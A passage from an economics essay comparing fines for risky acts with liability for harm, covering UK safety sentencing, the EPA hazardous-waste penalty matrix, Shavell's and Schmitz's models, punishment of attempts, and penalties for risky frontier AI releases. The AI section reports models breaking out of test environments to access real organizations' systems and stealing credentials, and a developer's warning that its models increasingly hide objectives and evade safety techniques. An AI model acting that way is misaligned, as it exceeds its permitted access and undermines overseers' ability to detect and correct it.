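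The court then adds £200,000 because the managers put safety off to cut costs, and subtracts £300,000 because the company has a good safety record and replaced the tank voluntarily. That leaves £1.7 million. The delay saved the company £100,000, which the court adds to the fine, since offending should not be cheaper than taking precautions. The court also considers the company's profits and the effect on jobs, but leaves the fine unchanged. If it then takes off a third for an early guilty plea, the fine is £1.2 million.

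The grade for likelihood makes a large difference. The starting point would have been £540,000 if the court had judged the likelihood to be low, and £2.4 million if high. Yet the Sentencing Council found that people testing the draft guideline disagreed about the likelihood in all but one scenario, and had particular trouble telling medium from high. One tester suggested reserving the highest grade for cases in which the harm had actually happened. That would have made grading easier, but it would also have confused the risk a company took with its luck, and the Council wanted courts to consider the risk first.

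Actual harm can still raise the penalty. If the tank had killed a worker, the court would have had to consider moving to category 1, where the starting point is a little over twice as high. The court shouldn't move up a category if the actual harm was less serious than the harm the company risked.

In Cooter's terms the fine is a sanction, because it depends heavily on the offender's state of mind. For this company, the starting point rises twentyfold, from £100,000 to £2 million, when culpability goes from low to very high. It rises about four and a half times when the likelihood of harm goes from low to high, although the real probabilities could easily differ a hundredfold.

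Turnover has a similarly large effect. A micro company with the same tank and culpability would start at £54,000 instead of £1.1 million. If both companies could pay, deterrence theory wouldn't justify the difference, because the expected harm is the same. The guideline is meant to produce a fine large enough to have "a real economic impact" on management and shareholders, and a smaller company can't pay as much. If the standard is unclear, a large fine could push large companies to take too much care, but this is little concern if the company knows how to comply.

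Under the guideline, concealment increases a fine and self-reporting reduces it, but no step increases the fine for offenses that are hard to detect. The company in the example saved £100,000 and paid £1.2 million, so the fine would have deterred a risk-neutral company only if the chance of paying it was above about 8%.

### The US matrix for hazardous waste

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grades risk in a similar way when companies mishandle hazardous waste. EPA's *Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA) Civil Penalty Policy* (2003) guides its staff in working out what penalty to seek. The policy, which Suarez (2003) sent to the agency's regional offices, adds up a penalty in parts:

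penalty = gravity + extra days ± adjustments + economic benefit.

The gravity part comes from a matrix. One side is the potential for harm, and the other is how far the violator departed from the requirement. These are the 2003 amounts:

| Potential for harm | Major deviation | Moderate deviation | Minor deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | $22,000–$27,500 | $16,500–$21,999 | $12,100–$16,499 |
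| Moderate | $8,800–$12,099 | $5,500–$8,799 | $3,300–$5,499 |
| Minor | $1,650–$3,299 | $550–$1,649 | $110–$549 |

Inflation adjustments have since raised the amounts. According to Lion Technology's *New Maximum Civil Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2025), the maximum under this law rose to $93,058 in January 2025.

Staff grade the potential for harm by considering how likely the violation was to expose people or the environment to hazardous waste and how bad the exposure would be. The severity depends on the amount and toxicity of the waste and on who or what is nearby. A violator gets no discount if the pollution happens to cause no harm because, according to Suarez, violators rarely control whether it does.

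A facility that inspects its containers twice a month instead of weekly has a moderate potential for harm, because a leak could go unnoticed for up to two weeks. Deviation from the requirement is graded separately. Having no security at all is a major deviation, while leaving a gate unlocked once is a minor one. Unlike a flat fine, this grading gives a violator some reason to comply partly.

The policy also covers violations that only weaken the regulatory system. A typed name where a shipping document needs a signature may have a minor potential for harm if the rest of the document is reliable. But the wrong wording in a trust agreement can have a major potential for harm if it leaves no money to close the site safely. Staff have to consider what the paperwork was for, which makes them less likely to punish harmless slips as if they were dangerous. This does not address companies that have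 flawed practices but perfect paperwork.

Staff combine probability and severity into one of three grades, and the statute caps the charge, so the matrix doesn't produce a charge equal to expected harm. A major risk of a $1 million spill and a major risk of a $100 million spill could fall in the same cell.

A violation's duration can affect the penalty more than the choice of cell. For each day from day 2 to day 180, staff can add 5% to 20% of the amounts in the cell. A 100-day violation in the top cell would then bring a total penalty of about $131,000 to $572,000 in 2003 amounts. Staff can also seek the full daily maximum. The agency often settles for less than it first proposes, because it learns of mitigating facts and avoids the cost and risk of a trial. It can also reduce a penalty for a violator that can't afford it.

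EPA then adds any significant economic benefit the violator gained by not complying. If a violator is certain to pay, taking back that gain and adding any positive gravity amount makes the violation unprofitable, even if the matrix gives a poor estimate of harm.

With imperfect detection, the gravity amount has to do more. If g is the gain and G the gravity amount after adjustments, the penalty deters a risk-neutral firm only if pA × (g + G) is greater than g, or

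G > g × (1 − pA)/pA.

For a firm that saves $100,000, G must be above $100,000 if the chance of paying is 50%, and above $900,000 if it is 10%.

That chance depends partly on policy. Fish and Walkley (2026), in *Client Notice EPA Memorandum*, describe an internal memo of December 5, 2025 in which EPA told its enforcement staff to make compliance the primary goal, ahead of prolonged negotiation or aggressive enforcement. If fewer violators pay penalties as a result, the amounts in the matrix will deter less unless EPA raises them.

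## Combining penalties for risky acts with liability for harm

In addition to EPA's penalties, a separate American statute makes companies liable for the harm their hazardous waste causes. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987 working paper, published 1990) gives other examples of this overlap. A drug company must test a drug before selling it and must also pay damages if the drug injures people. A cement plant must obey zoning rules, and its neighbors can still sue over the dust.

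Economists had usually treated regulation and liability as substitutes and recommended whichever was cheaper to run. On that view, using both looks wasteful. Several models offer different reasons why a state might want both.

### Shavell's model of joint use

In Shavell's 1984 model, each party spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, q(x), falls as x rises. The harm from an accident, h, ranges from a to b across parties. Each party knows its own h, but the regulator knows only the distribution of h. Every party has the same assets y and the same chance pH of having to pay if it causes harm.

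Let x(h) be the best level of care for a party that could do harm h, meaning the x that minimizes x + q(x)h. More dangerous parties should take more care, so x(h) rises with h.

Under liability alone, a party acts as if the harm were only pH × min(h, y), so its care is

x(pH × min(h, y)).

That is too little if victims sometimes fail to sue or the party can't pay in full. But care still rises with danger, at least until h reaches y.

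Under regulation alone, the regulator has to set one standard for everybody. The best one, sR, is the right level of care for a party of average danger:

sR = x(average h).

The safer parties then take too much care and the more dangerous ones too little. Shavell assumes that a party must meet the standard before it can operate. A fault-based fine for the act would have the same effect if it were large enough to make everyone comply.

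Under joint use, each party takes whichever is greater, the standard or the care that liability makes worthwhile. Shavell's Proposition 4 gives the best standard under joint use, sJ, and Proposition 5 gives the best policy overall:

| Strength of liability | Best standard under joint use | Who exceeds it | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete: pH = 1 and y is at least b | 0 | Everyone | Liability alone |
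| Weakened, but not too much | x(a) < sJ < sR | The more dangerous parties | Both |
| Very weak: pH or y is low enough | sJ = sR | Nobody | Regulation alone |

In the middle row, the standard is lower than it would be without liability. When regulation works alone, lowering the standard makes everyone less careful. With liability in place, it affects only the safer parties, and the old standard was asking too much of most of them. The regulator should therefore set sJ so that

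1 = −q′(sJ) × (average h among the parties it binds).

The last row is the important exception. If parties have few assets or victims seldom sue, even the most dangerous party has no incentive to do more than the standard requires. Liability may still compensate some victims, but only regulation affects how much care parties take.

When assets are below b, Shavell's conditions give a rough test for distinguishing the last two rows. Joint use certainly helps if pH × y, the most a party can expect to pay after an accident, exceeds the average harm. Liability certainly adds nothing if pH × y is no larger than a, the smallest harm. If pH × y is between a and the average harm, the answer depends on the details.

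### Shavell's numerical example

In Shavell's example, a party that spends x dollars on care causes harm with probability q(x) = e^(−x/10). The possible harms run from $10,000 to $100,000 in steps of $1,000, all equally likely. The best level of care is about $69 for a party that would cause the smallest harm and $92 for one that would cause the largest. A regulator acting alone would require $86.12 from every party, which is the best level for the average harm of $55,000.

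Shavell considers three combinations of assets and the chance of suit. The standards below are Shavell's, and the costs, which combine care and expected harm per party, follow from the formulas:

| Assets and chance of suit | Cost, regulation alone | Cost, liability alone | Cost, joint use | Best joint standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | $96.13 | $94.73 | $94.73 | $70 |
| $70,000 and 65% | $96.13 | $96.17 | $96.04 | $76 |
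| $60,000 and 50% | $96.13 | $99.44 | $96.13 | $86.12 |

The standard affects only parties that could do less than about $13,000 of harm in the first case and less than about $31,000 in the second. In the third, it binds everyone, and liability adds nothing.

Shavell ranks liability above regulation in the second case, but regulation comes out slightly ahead under the formulas. Using both is better than using either alone in that case, though only by a few cents. In the first case, using both improves on liability alone by about a tenth of a cent.

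Those totals leave out enforcement, which could easily cost more than joint use saves. Liability costs little to run when accidents are rare. Shavell puts the average chance of an accident under liability at about 0.0003 and assumes each accident costs the legal system $200. That comes to 6 cents per party (Shavell prints 18 cents, apparently by mistake). In the first case, adding a standard would be worthwhile only if checking compliance cost less than a tenth of a cent per party. Innes (2004), in *Enforcement costs, optimal sanctions, and the choice between ex-post liability and ex-ante regulation*, includes enforcement costs in that choice.

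Shavell also considers a regulator who knows something about the danger that the parties don't. Suppose part of the harm is common to all parties, and only the regulator knows whether it is $0, $10,000 or $20,000. With assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of suit, the best joint standard is $70 if the true figure is $10,000, which is what the parties expect on average, and $81 if it is $20,000. If it is $0, the parties already take more than enough care, and the regulator should set no standard. If the regulator knew of a much greater danger than the parties suspected, the standard would rise to sR, and liability would again add nothing.

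Shavell thinks existing law also roughly fits the theory of using regulation and liability together. Many risky activities are subject to both, regulatory requirements tend to be minimal, and a firm that meets them can usually still be liable for harm. Shavell adds that interest groups also shape these rules.

### What if courts could raise damages?

Shavell's case for joint use depends on victims sometimes failing to sue and courts not adjusting damages to make up for it. Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, shows that joint use never helps if courts apply the usual multiplier, setting damages at h/pH, and all parties have the same assets.

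With the multiplier, any party whose h is below pH × y takes exactly the right care. A standard low enough for liability to still affect some parties' care can only make the safest parties take too much. A higher standard determines how much care everyone takes, so liability has no effect. The state should therefore use either a standard or liability, depending on how much parties can pay.

In the second case of Shavell's example, the multiplier lowers the cost of liability alone from $96.17 to about $95.56, which is less than the $96.04 cost of using both regulation and liability with ordinary damages. In the third case, parties can pay so little that the multiplier lowers the cost only to about $98.12, and regulation alone remains best.

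Shavell had suggested that raising damages would leave the results essentially the same, because assets are limited anyway. Schmitz proves that this is wrong when everyone has the same assets. When assets differ, Schmitz finds a new reason to use a standard and liability together, which is that the standard controls the poor parties and liability makes some of the rich ones exceed it. In Shavell's example, a party that could do $100,000 of harm and pay for all of it would spend $92 on care, even if the standard required only $86.12. The best standard is again below sR, because the standard forces rich parties that pose little danger to take too much care.

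That reason no longer applies if the regulator can set a separate standard for each level of wealth. Poor parties would then face sR, and rich ones would face only liability. Schmitz notes that such a rule might violate guarantees of equal treatment.

This seems a better basis for combining penalties with liability than Shavell's, since wealth varies and few legal systems calculate a multiplier for each defendant. Real systems probably have both features, which would make the case for combining them stronger than it is in either model.

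### Joint use when the legal standard is uncertain

Kolstad and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that parties escape suit or run out of money. In their model, liability is fault-based and firms don't know how much care a court will demand. As in Calfee and Craswell's work, this uncertainty can lead firms to take too much care or too little. They are likely to take too little when the uncertainty is great, as it might be for a new technology such as genetic engineering, the paper's example.

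A minimum safety standard helps in the model because firms then know that courts won't demand less. Suppose the best amount for a firm to spend on care is $600,000. At that level, the last dollar prevents a dollar of expected harm, and $100,000 of expected harm remains. The firm thinks a court is equally likely to demand any amount up to $1.2 million. If it spends $600,000, it has a 50% chance of being found at fault, so the last dollar saves it 50 cents in expected damages. That dollar also makes a finding of fault slightly less likely, which saves another 8 cents. Because the last dollar saves the firm only 58 cents, the firm spends less than $600,000.

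Now suppose the regulator requires $500,000, and the firm concludes that courts will demand between $500,000 and $1.2 million. Its chance of being at fault if it spends $600,000 rises to 86%. The last dollar it spends then saves 86 cents plus 14 cents, or exactly a dollar, so the firm spends the ideal $600,000. If the regulator had required $600,000, the firm would have spent more. The best standard is therefore below the ideal level of care, as it is in Shavell's model, but for a different reason.

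The result depends on an assumption about how the standard changes the firm's beliefs, as Kolstad and colleagues acknowledge. If expected harm falls by about 1% for every extra $1,000 of care, the firm in this example would spend about $553,000 without any standard, so a $500,000 minimum affects it only by changing what it expects courts to require. The firm might instead think that courts that would have required less than $500,000 will now require exactly that. Its chance of being found at fault at $553,000 or $600,000 would then stay the same, and the minimum would not change its spending.

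In the model, a minimum standard makes matters worse if firms already take too much care. The model therefore does not justify adding regulation wherever courts are unpredictable.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment also titled *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found a gap in the proof. The proof uses average harm to calculate what a firm at fault pays, but courts may be more likely to find fault when the harm is unusually large. The proof works if courts award average rather than actual harm and the probability of an accident is unrelated to the court's view of the case.

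Schmitz's more basic objection is that regulation alone could achieve the ideal result in this model, because the regulator knows the right level of care and can enforce it with certainty. The paper therefore explains why a state that already has fault-based liability might add a standard, but not why it would want liability in the first place. In Shavell's model, the state needs liability because the regulator can't see how dangerous each party is.

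Using both penalties for risky acts and liability for harm may also help when damages can't fully compensate victims, as after a death or serious injury. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* finds that fault-based liability alone can be inefficient in these cases if victims can affect their own exposure to the danger.

### Charging for the same risk twice

Combining a regulatory standard with liability doesn't automatically charge a party twice for the same risk, because a party that meets the standard pays no fine. A strict act-based penalty, however, already charges for the expected harm, so adding liability charges for the same risk again.

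The storage tank has a 10% chance of doing $10 million of harm, so its expected harm is $1 million. If the state charges the owner $1 million for using the tank and also collects $10 million after a rupture, the owner expects to pay $2 million. That deters too much, just as a $20 million fine for a rupture would. The overlap is easy to miss because each penalty would be correct on its own.

Deducting the fine from any later damages hardly helps. The owner would pay $1 million up front and have a 10% chance of paying another $9 million, for an expected total of $1.9 million.

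The two expected penalties together should equal the expected harm. If the owner pays full damages with probability pH, the fine for the act should satisfy

pA × f + q × pH × h = qh,

which gives

f = (1 − pH) × qh/pA.

Suppose the state traces half of all ruptures and inspectors find a quarter of all bad tanks. Damages of $10 million cost the owner $500,000 on average. The act-based fine has to add the other $500,000 on average, so it should be $2 million instead of the $4 million that would be right without liability for harm. If the state traced every rupture and the owner could always pay, the act-based fine should be zero.

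The fine must be larger when the owner has limited assets. If the owner has only $4 million, expected damages are just $200,000, so the expected fine must be $800,000. That suggests a fine of $3.2 million. But an owner who has paid $3.2 million has only $800,000 left to lose in a rupture, so the fine also weakens the threat of damages. Allowing for this raises the required fine to about $3.37 million.

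To avoid double counting, the state should usually reduce the fine rather than damages, as Shavell (2010) explains in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*. The paper compares liability with a corrective tax, which is an act-based charge on a harmful activity. Shavell assumes that the tax depends only on how much of the activity a party does, since tracking every precaution would be impractical. Under the best combination, parties that victims sue pay for the whole harm, and the tax covers only the share of expected harm that liability misses.

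Suppose the tank owner can buy the $300,000 lining that cuts the chance of a rupture from 10% to 5%, and the state traces 80% of ruptures. If the owner must pay full damages for every traced rupture, the lining cuts the owner's expected damages by $400,000, so the owner buys it. The lined tank still creates $500,000 of expected harm, and the owner expects to pay $400,000 of that in damages, so the tax should be $100,000. If the state halved the damages and raised the tax to make up the difference, the lining would save the owner only $200,000, so the owner wouldn't buy it, even though it prevents $500,000 of expected harm.

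When expected harm varies between parties and the tax can't reflect this, Shavell finds that liable parties should still pay full damages. The tax should be positive but, under a general condition, lower than the average expected harm.

The formal model leaves out multipliers and limited assets, which favor a tax for the same reason that they favor a small, certain fine. For a disaster far larger than a firm's assets, liability covers very little of the expected harm, and the tax has to cover nearly all the rest. The risk of double counting is then small compared with the risk that a legislature reduces the tax by the full damages owed by law, when it should subtract only what the firm could pay.

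### Why the law punishes a near miss less

Criminal law also bases punishment partly on acts and partly on harms, in a way that has puzzled both philosophers and economists. In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, Lewis imagines two people who each shoot at an enemy with equal malice. One kills and the other misses by luck, and the killer gets the heavier sentence although both did the same thing. According to *Punishing Attempts*, a chapter in a criminal law treatise, most jurisdictions punish an attempted felony less severely than a completed one.

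In deterrence theory, punishing attempts as well as completed crimes allows shorter sentences to deter. Suppose each shooter has a 50% chance of killing, the police catch 60% of shooters whether or not they kill, and it takes an expected sentence of six years to deter them. If the law punishes only killings, the sentence has to be 20 years. If it also punishes misses, ten years for either outcome is enough. Shavell (1990), in *Deterrence and the Punishment of Attempts*, argues that punishing attempts is a fairly cheap way to raise the chance of punishment, compared with catching more of the people who do harm.

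Punishing a miss matters most when the sentence for the harm can't go any higher. If the law caps the sentence for killing at 15 years, punishing only killings produces an expected sentence of four and a half years, which is too little. A five-year sentence for a miss makes up the shortfall, much as an act-based fine does when a firm couldn't pay for the harm.

None of this explains why a miss should bring a lighter sentence. If a shot is equally likely to kill or miss, fifteen years for a killing and five for a miss deter a risk-neutral shooter as well as ten years for each. Shavell's *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* (1985) says that the deterrence argument for punishing attempts doesn't imply any advantage in punishing them less than completed crimes.

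According to Shavell's 1990 article, a court that knows exactly how dangerous an act was can impose the same punishment whether or not harm followed. If the court doesn't know, it has to estimate the chance that the attempt would have succeeded, and it should sometimes impose a lesser punishment when no harm followed.

Suppose half of all shooters fire from close range, with an 80% chance of killing, and half from far away, with a 20% chance. The court can't tell how far away a shooter stood. Among those who killed, four in five fired from close range, so their shots had an average 68% chance of killing. Among those who missed, the average was 32%. Sentences in proportion to those figures would be about twice as long for a killing as for a miss. Close-range shooters would also face a longer expected sentence than distant ones, even though the court never learns the distance. If witnesses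 could establish the distance, the court would no longer have this reason to punish killings more than misses.

A lighter sentence for a failed attempt can also affect what the offender does next. Someone who has fired once and missed has more reason to stop if killing the victim would bring a longer sentence. Shavell discusses such incentives to change course during an attempt, which are another example of Stigler's marginal deterrence.

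In *Impossibility, Subjective Probability, and Punishment for Attempts*, Friedman (1991) considers attempts that could never have succeeded, such as shooting into an empty bed in the belief that someone is asleep in it. Deterrence depends on what people believe when they decide to act, and a would-be killer rarely knows that the bed is empty. Punishing people who shoot into empty beds therefore helps deter those who would have shot into occupied ones. The argument is much weaker for someone who tries to kill with a magic spell, because deterring spells prevents no deaths. Some punishment might still be justified if people whose spells fail tend to try something more dangerous.

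Economists haven't settled whether the law is right to punish attempts less than completed crimes. Ferrante (2005) argues in *Deterrence and Crime Results* that traditional economic theory gives no reason to punish attempts less, and that the few economic arguments for doing so are mistaken. Ferrante still defends the lighter punishment, with three new arguments based on social and psychological conditions that the traditional theory leaves out.

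## Working out a penalty for a risky AI release

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, could plausibly cause more harm than they could pay for. In theory, that favors penalizing their risky acts, if enforcers can catch those acts often enough and judge roughly how dangerous they are. Evidence from late 2026 gives a fair idea of what one large developer could pay, but a much weaker idea of how much harm it could cause, how often enforcers would catch risky acts, and how well they could judge the danger.

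### What a developer could pay

The best figures come from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which had to disclose its finances when it filed to go public in October 2026. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that the company held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments and was heading for a valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion.

The cash is closer than the valuation to what the theory means by assets. The valuation is what investors would pay for the whole company, mostly in the hope of future profits. A company can turn some of that value into cash by selling shares or borrowing, and Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May. But investors would be much less willing to invest after one of the company's models had caused a disaster, which is when a harm-based fine would fall due. An act-based fine falls due while the company is still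 healthy, so it can probably draw on more of the company's value. Shavell's comparison leaves out this advantage because he assumes the wrongdoer has the same assets under both penalties.

Profits wouldn't cover much of a very large fine either. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash in the first half of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic would need more than 60 years to bring in $500 billion, although its revenue had grown fourteenfold in a year.

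The company has also promised other firms far more money than it has in cash. Tully counts $630 billion of contracts for computing capacity, of which Anthropic can't cancel about 70%, or $441 billion. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) gives a total of $750 billion, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. Anthropic gets computing power in return for these payments, so it would be wrong to subtract them all from its cash. They matter more if the company gets into trouble. Mills reports that Anthropic warned investors that missing some obligations could trigger defaults on others and cut off its access to computing.

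After a disaster, the victims would compete with those suppliers. If victims were owed $500 billion, suppliers claimed the full $441 billion, and both groups shared the $122 billion in proportion to their claims, the victims would get about $65 billion. The suppliers could rent their capacity to someone else, so their real claims would probably be smaller.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) uses two past disasters to show how large the harm from a catastrophe can be. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, about as much as Anthropic's cash. The coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, at least eight times the company's expected valuation. Insurance may not cover what a developer cannot pay. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that even the whole insurance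 industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Developers might therefore be unable to obey a law that required them to insure against the full harm.

But deterrence depends on what the owners would lose, which could be more than the victims would receive. If a disaster wiped out a company worth $1.8 trillion, its shareholders would lose $1.8 trillion even if the victims collected only $100 billion. A 1 in 1,000 chance of that is an expected loss of $1.8 billion, which might make the company careful even without a penalty.

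It's hard to know how far to rely on market pressure. Trout, who works for an AI underwriting company, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that it does much less to prevent catastrophes that hurt bystanders than accidents that hurt a company's own customers. Trout also points out that a company may expect the government to rescue it. Shareholders who count on a rescue don't expect to lose everything.

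### How often anyone would notice

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. The tests were meant to be offline, but a misconfiguration connected them to the internet, and the models had been told that everything was a simulation.

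The reported harm was small compared with the disasters people worry about. In the most serious case, the models took login credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data.

The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach before publishing hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic hadn't noticed either until it reviewed 141,006 test runs, although the earliest of the three cases dated from April. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January, which the first search had missed. The company came across the missing records in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

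Harm-based penalties usually rely on victims to report the harm, and these victims didn't know about it. If Anthropic had not looked, or had kept its findings quiet, the chance of a penalty for the harm (pH) might have been close to zero. A catastrophe would be much harder to miss, so pH could still be high for the largest harms. Even then, investigators would have to trace the harm to a particular model, which might be difficult if, for example, a criminal had used several.

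Even with perfect detection, a harm-based fine would have been too small to reflect the danger. Suppose an intrusion like these costs the victim $1 million to clean up, and the same lapse had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm from the rare outcome is $10 million, ten times the cleanup cost. A harm-based fine would leave out that $10 million whenever the rare outcome didn't happen, unless a court could add punitive damages for the near miss. A $100 billion fine in the one case in 10,000 would make up for this only if the company could pay it, and it might not have the money.

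An authority could set an act-based fine without an exact estimate of that risk. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand, and monitoring the logs as the tests ran, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Like theater sprinklers, those precautions are easy to describe and almost certainly worth the money. The authority could require them and fine any developer that runs such a test without them.

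The difficulty is catching the lapse, because the evidence is in the developer's own records. A fine can even discourage a developer from searching them. A lower fine for self-reporting can persuade a developer to disclose a lapse it already knows about, but gives it little reason to look for others. Outside reviews would help, and the fourth case, which Anthropic found while preparing for one, suggests that preparation alone can uncover lapses.

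None of this gives a number for pA, the chance of catching and penalizing the risky act. We know about lapses at companies that looked for them and published what they found, but nobody knows how many other lapses there were.

### Who understands the risk

Friedman argues that leading developers have more expertise and resources than their regulators, and that the technology changes faster than the rules. For example, a rule that requires safety audits only for models above a certain size would miss smaller models that later become just as dangerous. In Shavell's comparison, this is a reason to penalize harm, because a firm that knows the danger can respond to the threat of paying for any harm it causes.

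That reasoning holds only if the firm knows the danger. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. It warned that its ability to measure alignment, or how closely a model behaves as its developers intend, "may decline as a result." Its models also write much of its code and do some of its safety research, so a flaw in a model could affect the work meant to detect it. According to Mills, the company also warned that its models might work too fast for human reviewers.

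Expert estimates of the largest risk differ widely. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event at 5%, and a tenth put it at 25% or more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said 10% to 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop the underlying technology, has said more than 50%.

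These numbers are for AI as a whole, but setting a fine requires an estimate for one decision by one company. If a 5% total risk were split equally among 1,000 risky decisions, each would carry a risk of about 1 in 20,000, or about 1 in 2 million if there were 100,000 decisions. Nobody knows how many such decisions there will be, and some are surely much riskier than others.

A developer seems to know more than a regulator mainly about facts such as which tests it ran, what the results were and which safeguards it left out. Its advantage in judging the probability of a catastrophe is probably smaller. A regulator can get at least some of those facts by demanding records or sending inspectors, which weakens the usual argument for relying on harm-based penalties.

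### An invented example

Suppose a developer is about to release a model. All the numbers here are invented. Skipping a set of safeguards would save the company $200 million and create a 1 in 1,000 chance of $500 billion in harm, a risk that the safeguards would remove. The company has $100 billion, which is the most its owners can lose. The authorities are certain to trace a disaster to the company (pH = 1) and have a 50% chance of catching and penalizing it for skipping the safeguards (pA = 0.5).

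The expected harm is

qh = 1/1,000 × $500 billion = $500 million.

That is more than the $200 million saving, so the company should keep the safeguards.

If the state waits for harm, the right fine is $500 billion, but the company can pay only $100 billion. Its expected penalty is

1/1,000 × 1 × $100 billion = $100 million.

Skipping the safeguards therefore leaves the company $100 million better off on average, and society $300 million worse off.

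If the state penalizes the act, the right fine is

f = qh/pA = $500 million/0.5 = $1 billion.

The company can easily pay that. Its expected penalty is $500 million, so it keeps the safeguards.

The company would need assets of $200 billion for the harm-based penalty to deter it, but only $400 million for the act-based one. Deterrence also depends on how much the owners could lose in a disaster. If the company had a market value of $1 trillion and a disaster would wipe it all out, the owners would face an expected loss of $1 billion and would want the safeguards even without a fine.

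The state would do better to keep liability for harm alongside the fine. Damages would cost the company $100 million on average, so the fine should be $800 million instead of $1 billion. Liability would also give the company a reason to withdraw the model if it turned out to be more dangerous than expected, just as it gives a tank owner a reason to drain a cracked tank.

The assumption most likely to be too generous is the 50% chance of catching the act. A $1 billion fine deters this company only if that chance is above 20%, and the right fine rises quickly as the chance falls:

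| Chance of catching the act (pA) | Right fine | Most the company can expect to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1 billion | $50 billion |
| 5% | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| 0.5% | $100 billion | $500 million |
| 0.1% | $500 billion | $100 million |

At a detection rate of 0.5%, the right fine equals everything the company has, and at 0.1%, the act-based penalty is no better than waiting for the harm. The fine would probably exceed the statutory maximum at detection rates well above these, and the only remedy would be to catch more violations.

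### When the risk estimate is ten times too low or too high

Suppose the true risk is still 1 in 1,000, but the authority bases the fine on an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten.

| Authority's estimate | Estimated expected harm | Fine | Expected penalty | Does the company keep the safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $50 million | $100 million | $50 million | No |
| 1 in 1,000 (correct) | $500 million | $1 billion | $500 million | Yes |
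| 1 in 100 | $5 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion | Yes |

The low estimate makes the act-based fine weaker than the harm-based one, with an expected penalty of $50 million instead of $100 million. Society loses $300 million on average, the same as if the state had waited for harm before imposing a fine.

The high estimate does no damage here, because this company should keep its safeguards anyway. But if the safeguards cost $2 billion, the company would buy them to avoid an expected penalty of $5 billion. They would still prevent only $500 million of expected harm, so society would lose $1.5 billion. The company might also give up on a release that was worth having. So which mistake is worse depends on what the safeguards cost.

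The authority doesn't need to know the exact risk, only whether it is above 1 in 2,500, the point at which the expected harm equals the safeguards' $200 million cost. If it is confident that the risk is higher, it can require the safeguards and fine any company that skips them. With a 50% chance of detection, any fine above $400 million would be enough to deter this. This is the advantage Cooter saw in sanctions over prices. It seems especially valuable for AI, where an authority may have good reasons to think a precaution worthwhile but no good way to price the risk.

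Suppose the plausible range includes 1 in 2,500, and the authority thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. The average is about 1 in 270, which gives an expected harm of $1.85 billion, so the safeguards are still well worth requiring. The highest estimate accounts for about 90% of that average. When estimates differ by factors of ten, the right policy depends mainly on how much weight to give the highest one, and experts are likely to disagree about that.

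A harm-based penalty avoids the authority's errors, but its effect depends on how accurately the developer estimates the risk. The fictional company would keep its safeguards under the harm-based rule only if it thought the risk was at least 1 in 500, twice the true figure. A company that thought the risk was 1 in 10,000 would expect to pay $10 million. Trout suggests that overconfidence is common in young industries with many start-ups, and mentions the winner's curse. If several developers make honest but imperfect estimates of the same risk, the one that goes ahead is likely to be the one with the lowest estimate, so the release could be a mistake even if their average estimate is right. An act-based fine is less exposed to this problem because it can deter a company that doesn't believe in the danger, as long as the company believes it could be fined.

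### A one-in-a-million chance of extinction

Suppose that skipping the safeguards instead creates a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. Valuing 8 billion lives at $10 million each puts the harm at $80 quadrillion, which is hundreds of times the world's annual output. The expected harm is

1/1,000,000 × $80 quadrillion = $80 billion.

The company still has $100 billion, so the most a harm-based penalty can threaten is

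1/1,000,000 × $100 billion = $100,000.

Even that is too high, since nobody would be left to collect it. The managers would die too, but at these odds fear for their own lives adds very little deterrence. A manager who values their own life at $10 million would count a one-in-a-million chance of losing it as a cost of $10.

The right act-based fine is the expected harm of $80 billion divided by 0.5, or $160 billion, which the company can't pay. It can pay at most $100 billion, so the expected fine is at most half of that, or $50 billion. This is half a million times the expected harm-based penalty, but still $30 billion less than the expected harm.

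A threat of $50 billion is far more than enough to deter a company that would save $200 million. The shortfall harms society only if the company would gain between $50 billion and $80 billion. Gains that large are possible for companies that investors value in trillions. In such cases, the state could raise the chance of catching the act to 80%, which would make the largest possible threat equal the expected harm, or refuse permission for the release.

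Taking everything the company owns would also create the problem that Stigler described. If the company already loses all its assets for taking a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, it has no financial reason to avoid a one-in-a-thousand risk. A fault-based fine of a little over $400 million is enough to make the company keep the $200 million safeguards, and the state can still fine it much more for something worse.

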